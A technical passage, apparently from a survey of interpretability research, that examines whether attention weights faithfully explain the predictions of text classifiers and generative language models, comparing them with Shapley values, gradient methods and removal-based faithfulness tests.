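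Even if only one set of attention weights produces a given output, those weights can misrank the words' importance. Suppose a text contains only "film", with a readout of 0.1 and a weight of 0.6, and "awful", with a readout of −3.0 and a weight of 0.4. The output is −1.14, and no other attention weights produce it, so an adversarial search would find no alternative. Attention still ranks "film" first, although it contributes only 0.06 to the output and "awful" contributes −1.2.

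The alternative weights refute a causal claim that people often read into heatmaps, that the model classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste". The model would have made the same prediction with its attention on "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such alternatives are a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful account of how the input leads to the output, though not for someone who wants only a plausible one. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten go further in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, asserting that attention layers over text can't provide causal explanations at all. The experiments don't support so general a conclusion, because changing the weights did change the prediction in the positive diabetes summaries and the sentence-pair tasks.

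A separate question is whether the learned weights rank items wrongly. Serrano and Smith tested this more directly than any adversarial search does, by removing items in ranked order. They found that attention often doesn't rank highest the hidden states whose removal would change the model's decision. Those hidden states contain information from many words, so even a perfect ranking of them wouldn't necessarily rank the words correctly.

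## How far importance methods agree, and what removing tokens shows

Jain and Wallace treated the weak correlation between attention and other importance scores as evidence against attention. That argument holds only if the other scores agree reasonably well with each other. Gradients and leave-one-out scores did agree in Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifiers, but those two scores are closely related. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with five other methods and added a transformer. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) reported the same correlations in more detail and developed the argument.

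### Attention and five other methods

The five methods are LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation on the text with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the tokens, so a token can have a score even where the gradient is zero. Grad-SHAP, which is built on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which is built on DeepLIFT, are fast approximations to Shapley values. Methods that needed a reference input used padding tokens.

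Neely and colleagues trained three copies of each model and explained 500 test texts per copy. Two of the datasets, SST and IMDB, contain single texts, while SNLI, the similar MNLI, and the Quora questions contain pairs. They used raw attention weights for a BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. An appendix also reports results for attention flow on every dataset except IMDB, where the texts were too long.

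The table gives the mean Kendall's tau for the SHAP variants. Where a cell has two values, the first is for Grad-SHAP and the second for Deep-SHAP.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention with SHAP | DistilBERT: rollout with SHAP | DistilBERT: flow with SHAP | BiLSTM: Grad-SHAP with Deep-SHAP | DistilBERT: Grad-SHAP with Deep-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.11, 0.14 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.08, 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
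| IMDB | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.14, 0.23 | – | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.25, 0.29 | 0.16, 0.18 | 0.06, 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| MNLI | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.19, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.02, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.23 | 0.02, 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The highest correlation with attention is 0.29, which means that the two rankings disagree on 35 per cent of token pairs. Attention flow does no better than rollout, as one would expect, because its payoff function isn't the model's output.

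These results are hard to interpret because Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, compared in the last column, are supposed to approximate the same quantity, yet their rankings for DistilBERT are almost unrelated. At least one of them must be a poor approximation, so a low tau between rollout and either variant is weak evidence of how rollout compares with exact Shapley values. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, because Grad-SHAP averages gradients at random points between the reference and the input. Integrated gradients uses evenly spaced points instead. With a single reference, it and Grad-SHAP should converge on the same scores, but their tau for DistilBERT was only 0.39 to 0.55.

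### Is attention the odd one out?

The next table averages the published correlations by dataset, which gives a clearer answer. Neely and colleagues left out the comparisons of each SHAP variant with the method it is built on, and the table does the same.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention with the five methods | BiLSTM: the methods with each other | DistilBERT: rollout with the five methods | DistilBERT: the methods with each other |
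|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| IMDB | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| All five | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

For BiLSTMs that read a single text, the other methods agree fairly well with each other but poorly with attention. Most of the dispute was about models of this kind, and Jain and Wallace's observation still holds for them with these methods. For DistilBERT, attention rollout agrees with the five methods slightly better than they agree with each other. (The methods' average of 0.11 excludes related pairs. Including them would raise it to 0.19, about the same as rollout's.) Because every method has a low correlation with the others on DistilBERT, a low correlation there isn't evidence against attention in particular.

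The BiLSTMs also relied little on attention. With equal weights, they lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every dataset, even SNLI, where Vashishth and colleagues' model lost about 42 points. The difference supports the architectural explanation of that model's loss. In Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM, the classifier receives a summary of both sentences, so neither sentence has to affect the prediction through the other's attention weights. With equal weights, DistilBERT lost 18 points on MNLI and about 10 on SNLI.

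### The case against agreement as a test

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. They argue that if the established methods don't agree with each other, it is unreasonable to demand that attention match them. They also doubt that a single correct ranking exists. For example, when two words together create a contradiction between sentences, there may be no correct way to rank one above the other.

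They also argue that similar heatmaps can have unrelated rankings. In one SST sentence, nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", yet the average tau is 0.01. Mohankumar and colleagues had used Pearson's correlation to avoid this problem, but Neely and colleagues report similar results with it. Noise among the unimportant words therefore probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Differences in sign might explain some of it if Neely and colleagues ranked signed scores rather than absolute values, but their description of the method doesn't specify which they used.

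Disagreement between two methods does establish something about them. Suppose their rankings have a tau of $t$, so that they disagree on a share $(1-t)/2$ of the pairs. On each of those pairs, any third ranking must disagree with one of the two. If the third ranking is the correct one, at least one method must therefore have a tau with it of no more than

$$\frac{1+t}{2}$$

For the DistilBERT average of 0.11, this limit is about 0.55. If a perfect ranking exists, at least one method in such a pair is well short of it, but we can't tell from the limit which one, and both could still be moderately accurate.

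Ruling out agreement between methods as a form of evaluation would discard some useful information. Measuring agreement can reveal a noisy approximation, as with Grad-SHAP, and it is a proper test when researchers build a task whose correct ranking they know. Neely and colleagues accept this second use in the 2021 paper and recommend diagnostic tests for all other cases. The 2022 paper instead emphasizes asking people whether explanations match their intuition, with diagnostic tests as a supplement. This is a worse approach if the aim is to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility.

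### Disagreement among the top words

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

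Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that they also put in the same position. For an LSTM trained on AG News, they compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text's length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 between the gradient and input-times-gradient methods.

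They describe the first result as disagreement on over 90 per cent of the top features, but rank agreement is a very strict measure. If one method's top three words are "awful", "waste" and "time", and another's are "film", "awful" and "waste", they share two words, but rank agreement is zero because neither word has the same rank in both lists. For a text of 44 words, random rankings would give, on average, a feature agreement of 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. The methods agree better than chance on which words matter, but poorly on their exact order.

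Attention wasn't among the methods tested, so these results apply only to the methods that attention is compared with. In a follow-up survey, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a model with seven features. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, perhaps only because of its reputation.

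### Several Shapley values for one model

Someone might hope to settle such conflicts by computing exact Shapley values, since Shapley's theorem guarantees that they are unique. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this guarantee means little in practice, because the payoff function isn't unique. They compare three ways to define it, where $x_S$ is the part of the input that stays, $x'$ is a substitute input, and $D$ is a distribution of inputs:

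$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Fixed baseline:}\quad & v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})\\
\text{Random baseline:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\, f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})\\
\text{Conditional:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\big]
\end{aligned}$$

For text, a fixed baseline could replace each absent word with a mask. A random baseline takes the absent words from other texts, whether or not they fit. The conditional payoff uses only replacements that are likely given the words that remain. The output can vary too. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explaining a model's probability, its log-odds or its final decision can change the sign of a feature's Shapley value and which feature is most important. (The log-odds are the raw output of a two-class classifier, before the squashing function turns it into a probability.)

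The two-word review "not awful" illustrates the choice between deleting absent words and replacing them with likely ones. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the full review log-odds of 2, where positive numbers mean a positive review. With deletion, "not" alone gets −0.5 and "awful" alone gets −3. With replacement, "not" is often followed by words such as "good", and the average output is −3. "Awful" is preceded by words such as "really", and the average is also −3. When both words are absent, the log-odds are 0 under either method.

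| Payoff | Neither word | "not" only | "awful" only | Both | Shapley value of "not" | Shapley value of "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, deletion | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| Log-odds, likely replacements | 0 | −3 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability, deletion | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.047 | 0.881 | 0.355 | 0.025 |

"Awful" counts slightly against the positive prediction in the first row, has the same value as "not" in the second, and counts slightly in favour in the third. The third row differs from the first because the probability can't fall far below 0.047, however negative the log-odds become, so the negative effect of "awful" alone looks smaller. The classifier's attention weights are the same in all three rows, so whether they agree with the Shapley values depends on which row a researcher computes.

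Sundararajan and Najmi's main objection to the conditional payoff is that it can credit a feature the model never uses. In their example, a model squares $y$ and ignores $x$. Usually $x$ is 1 and $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, but in a very rare case both are 5. The output is then 25, about 22.5 above the average. Because $x = 5$ occurs only together with $y = 5$, either value alone is enough to determine the output, and the conditional payoff gives each feature a Shapley value of 11.25. The null player property still holds for the payoff, but it no longer means that a feature the model ignores gets zero. Similarly, if a classifier's output depends only on whether the word "refund" appears, "demanded" could get some of the credit if it makes "refund" a likely replacement elsewhere in the text.

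They recommend the fixed baseline, which gives unused features a score of zero and has its own uniqueness result. With text, however, it produces inputs no one would write, and researchers still have to choose the baseline. The conditional payoff avoids unnatural inputs in principle, but exact matches for several words are rare in any collection of texts. In practice, a second model has to supply the replacements, so the scores depend partly on which replacements that model tends to produce.

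The names of these payoffs vary between papers. Sarpong and Commey use "interventional" for a payoff that replaces absent features with reference values, whereas *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it only for replacements that follow the causal structure of the data. Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional payoff generally gives different Shapley values from one that ignores the links between features.

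### Removing the top-ranked tokens

Removal tests take a method's top-ranked tokens out of the text and measure how far the model's confidence falls, so they don't need to treat one importance score as the standard for another. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made this approach part of an early benchmark for explanations in NLP. Its seven datasets range from SNLI sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to reports of medical trials averaging almost 4,800. Annotators marked the passages that support the correct answer in all of them.

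DeYoung and colleagues use overlap with the marked passages to measure plausibility, and two other quantities to measure faithfulness. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected tokens and $r$ is the selected tokens alone. If the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the selected tokens and 0.8 with nothing else, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, despite what the second name suggests.

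Both quantities depend on how many tokens the explanation selects. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the fall in confidence over several sizes. With $x^{(k)}$ as the text without its top $k$ per cent of tokens and $K$ as the set of sizes,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[p(x) - p(x^{(k)})\big]$$

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) lists the sizes of ERASER's token subsets as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim to have found the best measures, and they call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

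In the earlier one-layer example with "film", "superb" and "awful", Shapley values score worse or better than attention on this test depending on whether the ranking keeps their signs. The model's output of 0.36 corresponds to a probability of 0.589 for "positive". Ranking by attention removes "film" and then "superb", which changes the probability to 0.679 and then 0.047, an average fall of 0.23 from the original. Ranking by absolute Shapley value removes "superb" and then "awful", and the average fall is only 0.12 because removing "awful" raises the probability again. Ranking by signed Shapley value removes "superb" and then "film", for an average fall of 0.36.

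Attention weights have no sign, which puts them at the same disadvantage here as in Serrano and Smith's tests. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) observe in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that papers often leave out how they treated signs, and that readers may have to check the code.

### A comparison of sixteen methods

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran removal tests on transformer classifiers for five datasets. They masked the top-ranked 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent of tokens and averaged the falls in probability. They then repeated the test with the bottom-ranked tokens, where a good ranking should cause only a small fall. They did not include a random ranking, but its top and bottom tokens would both be random sets, so on average the two tests would give the same result. The gap between a ranking's two results therefore measures how much information it contains.

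| Method | SST: top | SST: bottom | SST: gap | IMDB: top | IMDB: bottom | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.184 | 0.164 | 0.329 | 0.151 | 0.178 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.231 |
| Attention flow (with barrier) | 0.371 | 0.199 | 0.172 | 0.313 | 0.061 | 0.252 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.382 | 0.197 | 0.185 | 0.367 | 0.039 | 0.328 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.150 | 0.251 | 0.350 | 0.026 | 0.324 |
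| Flow of weights times gradients | 0.427 | 0.084 | 0.343 | 0.498 | 0.014 | 0.484 |

All six methods have a positive gap on both datasets, so raw attention contains information about which tokens the model's predictions depend on, though less than integrated gradients does. The last row is Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's own method, which had the highest top-token score on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, Yelp, it scored 0.429, while a version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.443.

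On IMDB, attention flow scores below raw attention when the top tokens are masked, 0.313 compared with 0.329. But masking its bottom tokens does much less harm, so its gap is larger. Flow apparently identifies unimportant words in long reviews better than raw attention does, while being less good at finding the few that matter most. Anyone who read only the top-token column would conclude that tracing attention through the layers had made it worse. (The bottom-token result for flow on the Amazon reviews, 0.388, repeats its top-token score exactly and is probably a copying error.)

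KernelSHAP does worse on SST than one might expect from a method based on removing words. Masking the tokens it ranks lowest does slightly more harm than masking those ranked lowest by raw attention. Too few samples would produce this pattern. When Eggen and colleagues calculated the Shapley values of the output exactly, on short sentences, those values clearly outperformed averaged attention.

How methods compare also depends on whether the change is measured in probability or in its logarithm. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also report the average change in log probability, for which lower numbers are better in the top-token test. On SST, ranking tokens by attention gradients does slightly better than raw attention on probability (0.354 against 0.348) but much worse on log probability (−0.313 against −0.973). The logarithm gives much more weight to texts where the model's confidence falls almost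 to zero.

### Unnatural inputs and favoured methods

A review with 90 per cent of its tokens masked is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Madsen and colleagues point out that masked language models such as BERT are usually pre-trained with only 12 or 15 per cent of tokens masked, and that fine-tuning may remove their ability to handle masks. The classifier's confidence may therefore fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because an important word is missing.

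This objection is weaker when comparing methods than when interpreting a single result. Every method masks the same number of tokens, so a general drop in the model's confidence would raise all their scores alike. The comparison is biased only if some rankings leave stranger texts than others, as can happen when one removes whole phrases and another removes scattered punctuation.

Other ways of altering the input may help. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used a separate model to rewrite the important tokens. A statistical check accepted the rewritten texts as normal input but, for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, often rejected texts with masked or deleted tokens. However, the score then also depends on the rewriting model. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) keeps every token but blanks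 out random parts of each token's vector, in proportion to the token's importance. Unlike the ordinary test, this can distinguish between two explanations that select the same tokens but score them differently.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on masked texts, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining, and the pattern of masks can itself reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues instead included masked texts in the original fine-tuning. They left half of each training batch intact and, in each text of the other half, masked a randomly chosen share of the tokens, from none to all. They used a statistical test to check that masked inputs were no longer unusual for the model. They also recalculated the importance scores after each round of masking, so that a word could move up the ranking once its duplicate was gone.

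Madsen and colleagues tested nine importance measures this way with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Masking-based measures were consistently more faithful than gradient-based ones. The researchers attribute this to the training, which makes masked inputs normal for the model both in computing the scores and in testing them.

But the test also favours such scores by design. If it removes a single token, no other ranking can beat signed leave-one-out scores that use the same output and removal rule, because the top-scoring token is by definition the one whose removal lowers the confidence most. The advantage weakens as the test removes more tokens, because leave-one-out ignores how they interact. Another of the nine measures avoids this limit by searching directly for the masking order that does best on the test. Its success shows that the search works, but is not evidence that masking is the right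 definition of importance. An attention weight could accurately describe how a layer combined its inputs and still do badly on such a test.

### Purpose-built scores or attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, think the debate about attention has overlooked the simpler question of why anyone should use attention to explain predictions at all. In most papers, the goal is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the intended reader is a model developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a convincing one. Gradient, propagation and removal scores, which Bastings and Filippova call saliency methods, are designed to identify those words.

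Bastings and Filippova's main argument is that a saliency method typically follows the whole calculation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe only one step of it and apply to vectors that may already mix several words. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could simply use the gradients. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

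They accept that studying what attention heads do is a legitimate aim in itself, and that attention may suit other users, such as people who complete a task faster when a display directs them to the relevant text. They endorse no particular saliency method, and they concede that some are unreliable, that removing words creates unnatural inputs, and that a score for each word explains a deep network only in a narrow sense.

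The best case for attention is that methods designed to measure importance disagree with one another and aren't always more accurate. In Neely and colleagues' DistilBERT experiments, the choice of method changed the ranking almost completely, so "use a saliency method" isn't yet specific enough advice for a transformer. On Yelp, raw attention had a top-token score of 0.383, compared with 0.361 for LIME and 0.385 for KernelSHAP. The method that did best overall in that comparison also uses attention weights in its calculation.

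That reply is a better reason for caution about saliency methods than for using raw attention. Integrated gradients beat raw attention in the top-token test on all five datasets, by between 0.02 and 0.09, and in the bottom-token test on four of them. A version of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's method that uses the gradients without the attention weights scored 0.412 on SST and 0.491 on IMDB. Multiplying by the weights raised those scores to 0.427 and 0.498, while flow with the weights alone scored 0.371 and 0.313. The attention weights help slightly, but most of the improvement comes from the gradients, as one would expect from Bastings and Filippova's argument.

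## Attention and ablation in generative language models

Most of the models discussed so far classify text. Generative language models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat. They are decoder-only transformers, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking.

### What changes from classifiers

Causal masking favours early tokens in any score that adds up the attention a token receives. Suppose every token in a four-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first token then receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 in total, and the last only 0.25. Using only the weights from the last position, where the model predicts the next token, avoids this problem within a single layer.

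Each generated token also needs its own explanation. If a model answers a question about a biography with "Marie Curie", the payoff for "Curie" is its probability given the question, the biography and the word "Marie". Deleting a sentence from the biography might greatly reduce the probability of "Marie" but barely affect "Curie", because the first name is enough to predict the surname. To explain the whole answer, researchers can keep it fixed and use the sum of its tokens' log probabilities as the payoff. By additivity, each Shapley value for the whole answer is the sum of the corresponding values for the tokens' log probabilities.

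A heatmap also has to summarise many more attention heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested models including GPT-2, with 144 heads; the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with 512; and OPT-1.3B, with 768. All three are small by current standards.

### Attention sinks

Language models often put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Dangal and Shakya encountered one while measuring how average attention declines with distance. In Llama 3.2 1B, attention to the token 95 places back was 87 per cent lower than attention to the token 5 places back. At exactly 100 places, attention jumped to 3.7 times its level at 5 places in Llama 3.2 1B and 2.6 times in OPT-1.3B. They attribute the jump to their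 sampling, which at that distance included the start of the text, and they left that distance out of their analysis.

One likely reason for sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must assign all of its attention even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient target because every later token can attend to it. If its value vector is also short, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separator token, the attention adds little to the head's output.

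Suppose an attention sink has a weight of 0.7 and a readout of 0, "superb" has a weight of 0.2 and a readout of 2.0, and "film" has a weight of 0.1 and a readout of 0.1. The output, which is the sum of each weight times its readout, is 0.41. The sink has more than twice the attention of the two words together, but it contributes nothing when attention is held fixed. Removing it would raise the output to 1.37, because the words would share its weight. In a real model, the next token would probably become the sink, since sinks depend more on position than on meaning. The weight on a sink can therefore show how strongly a head is acting, but not which words carry the evidence. If many heads have sinks, an average over heads mostly shows where the sinks are.

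### Similar attention, different effects

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when an open model can be used to explain a closed one, whose attention weights outsiders can't see. They used eleven models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families. Their main dataset, BoolQ, consists of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt, they measured the model's log-odds of "true" over "false", then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change. They deleted sentences from the instructions and the question as well as the passage, for a total of 27,516 segments in 3,270 prompts.

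They had access to the attention weights of four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the attention from the last position over all heads and layers and summed it over the tokens in each segment. The table gives $r^2$, the squared Pearson correlation, for pairs of these five models.

| Measure in one model | Measure in the other model | Lowest $r^2$ | Median $r^2$ | Highest $r^2$ |
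|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | Mean attention | 0.747 | 0.904 | 0.984 |
| Deletion effect | Deletion effect | 0.089 | 0.399 | 0.561 |
| Mean attention | Deletion effect | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.042 |
| Attention rollout | Deletion effect | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.063 |

The models attend to very similar parts of the prompt, but one model's attention barely predicts the effect of removing a sentence from another model's prompt ($r^2$ = 0.005, a correlation of about 0.07). Random variation between runs can't explain this weak correlation, because these five models gave identical results in five repeat runs.

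Two findings suggest that the shared attention patterns have little to do with how the models reach their answers. The smallest Qwen model's predictions agreed poorly with those of the other models, yet it attended to much the same tokens as the larger Qwen models. Chlenski and colleagues also grouped prompts by how confident the Qwen models were. From the least to the most confident group, the average within-prompt $r^2$ between two models' deletion effects rose from 0.27 to 0.61, while for rollout it stayed at about 0.96. Shared tendencies, such as attention sinks or a bias toward certain parts of the prompt, could produce this stability.

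### Signed effects and same-model comparisons

The deletion effects in the table are positive if a sentence supports "true" and negative if it supports "false". Attention weights are never negative, so their correlation with these effects could be zero even if they measured the size of each effect perfectly. For example, four sentences might have effects of 3, −3, 1 and −1 and attention weights of 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. The weights' correlation with the signed effects is 0, but their correlation with the absolute values is 1.

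In an appendix, Chlenski and colleagues repeated the comparison using absolute effects. This time they used each open model's attention to predict the effects in all the other models, including the closed ones.

| Predictor of the effect in another model | Signed effect, all segments | Absolute effect, all segments | Absolute effect, passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
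| Attention rollout | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Size of the change in the final internal vector | – | 0.108 | 0.425 |

Mean attention therefore contains some information about how much a sentence matters. Part of the 0.199 comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect when deleted, as expected, since the model no longer has a question to answer. For passage sentences alone, the figure is 0.136, or 0.114 after correcting for sentence length. The last row uses the distance that a deletion moves the model's final vector, which predicts the effect of deleting a passage sentence much better than attention does.

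These medians compare attention in one model with effects in another, but someone looking at a heatmap wants to know about attention and effects in the same model. The high agreement between the models' attention weights limits how different the same-model result could be. If two models' attention weights have a correlation of $\rho$, and the first model's attention has a correlation of $c$ with the second model's effects, then the correlation $r$ between the second model's own attention and effects must satisfy

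$$\rho c - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-c^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \rho c + \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-c^2)}$$

If two models have an $r^2$ of 0.904 between their attention weights and 0.005 between attention and signed effects, the same-model $r^2$ between attention and signed effects can be at most about 0.14. Raw averaged attention is therefore a poor guide to signed effects even within a typical model. For absolute effects, where the $r^2$ is 0.199, the same-model value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.49, so averaged attention might be a fair guide to the size of effects in its own model or almost useless. These limits are rough because they treat separate medians as if they came from one pair of models.

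Leave-one-out effects are also an incomplete standard for this task, because deleting single sentences can't show the importance of information missing from the passage. Chlenski and colleagues point out that the evidence for a "true" answer is usually in one sentence, whereas a "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out.

The effects do carry over between models when one sentence is decisive. On the one-third of prompts where Qwen 14B's answer depended most on a single passage sentence, the same sentence had the largest effect in both Qwen and GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent on the other prompts. On the same one-third, the sentence sharing the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's top sentence 63 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen sentence matched it 29 per cent of the time.

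### Removal tests for generated text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared raw attention from the last layer with gradient and removal methods within each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. For generated text, they ran the faithfulness test at every fifth token and averaged the results.

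They build on an existing test that uses a token's importance score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping its embedding rather than replacing it with a zero vector. The test favours methods that give high scores overall, because they keep more of the text. On IMDb reviews, attention kept 17 words on average and random scores kept 80. Random scores beat attention on sufficiency by 0.132 to 0.052, although they contain no information about the text.

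Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They then average the results over values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. Higher scores are better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, unlike in ERASER, where a good selection has low sufficiency.

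On average across the five datasets, attention beat random scores on sufficiency in both models, by 0.493 to 0.427 in the first and 0.461 to 0.365 in the second. The best methods scored only slightly higher than attention, at 0.505 and 0.467. On comprehensiveness, attention was about level with random scores, at 0.768 against 0.779 in the first model and 0.507 against 0.499 in the second.

The averages of 0.768 and 0.779 depend heavily on BoolQ, where that model's scores are several times larger than on most other datasets. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.567 and random scores average 0.502. Attention did better in Llama 3.1 70B, with the highest average sufficiency of any method (0.619) and the second-highest comprehensiveness (0.416, compared with 0.377 for random scores).

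A simpler test removes tokens in ranked order, 5 per cent at a time, and measures how often the predicted label flips (the deletion score). A second version adds tokens in ranked order and measures how often the label still differs from the original (the insertion score). A good ranking has a high deletion score and a low insertion score. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Deletion: attention | Deletion: random | Deletion: DeepLIFT | Insertion: attention | Insertion: random | Insertion: DeepLIFT |
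|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.257 | 0.177 | 0.196 | 0.085 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| SST | 0.331 | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.182 | 0.258 | 0.202 |
| BoolQ | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.296 | 0.189 | 0.209 | 0.099 |

On the two sentiment datasets, attention clearly beats both random order and DeepLIFT. On BoolQ, it is barely better than random order, while DeepLIFT does well. This suggests that the weak results in *Surrogate Fidelity* may partly reflect the task. The correct answer to a BoolQ question depends on how the passage relates to the question, whereas a word like "awful" is evidence of a negative review almost anywhere. The results also depend on the model. In Mistral, attention does clearly better than random order on BoolQ (0.278 against 0.234 for deletion), though not as well as DeepLIFT (0.304).

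### Multiplying attention by a gradient

Huang and Chan also propose a method of their own, Grad-ELLM, which gives token $i$ in one layer the score

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o} \cdot v_i\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the raw output for the next token, $o$ is the output of the attention block at the last position, $v_i$ is the token's value vector and $\lambda_i$ is a token weight. This is close to the fixed-attention contribution $a_i u_i$ in the one-layer model, with the gradient replacing the readout. But it sets negative contributions to zero and uses rescaled raw attention scores for $\lambda_i$ instead of softmax weights, which spreads the scores over more tokens. The method takes 0.32 seconds per review with Llama, compared with 0.31 for attention alone and 45.2 for a method that zeroes each token's representation in turn.

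Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness in all three models. However, for each dataset and model, Huang and Chan combined whichever number of layers scored best on the measures used to compare the methods, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage. In the model with the very large BoolQ scores, raw attention has a slightly higher average than Grad-ELLM if BoolQ is excluded (0.567 to 0.550).

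Huang and Chan also ran the soft removal test with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that removing a token changed only the content the weights act on. In this test, several methods consistently beat raw attention. They infer that some heavily attended words have little effect on the output, as the one-layer model predicts for words with small readouts.

### Moving attention towards function tokens

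Dangal and Shakya instead changed the attention weights and checked whether the model improved. They suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) pass information along a text, and that more attention to them would help a model use distant context. Their method adds a constant $\delta$ to the raw attention score of every function token, in every head and layer, before the softmax.

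With $\delta = 2$, the average attention to function tokens five places back rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. These relative increases are surprisingly small, because adding 2 to a raw score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. If function tokens held 30 per cent of a head's attention, their share should rise to 76 per cent. Their share would already have to be nearly 80 per cent to rise by only a quarter. The check also covered only this one distance, while most of the reported effects are at longer ones.

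The change had no significant benefit in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. In OPT-1.3B, it helped by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and hurt by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, it hurt by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

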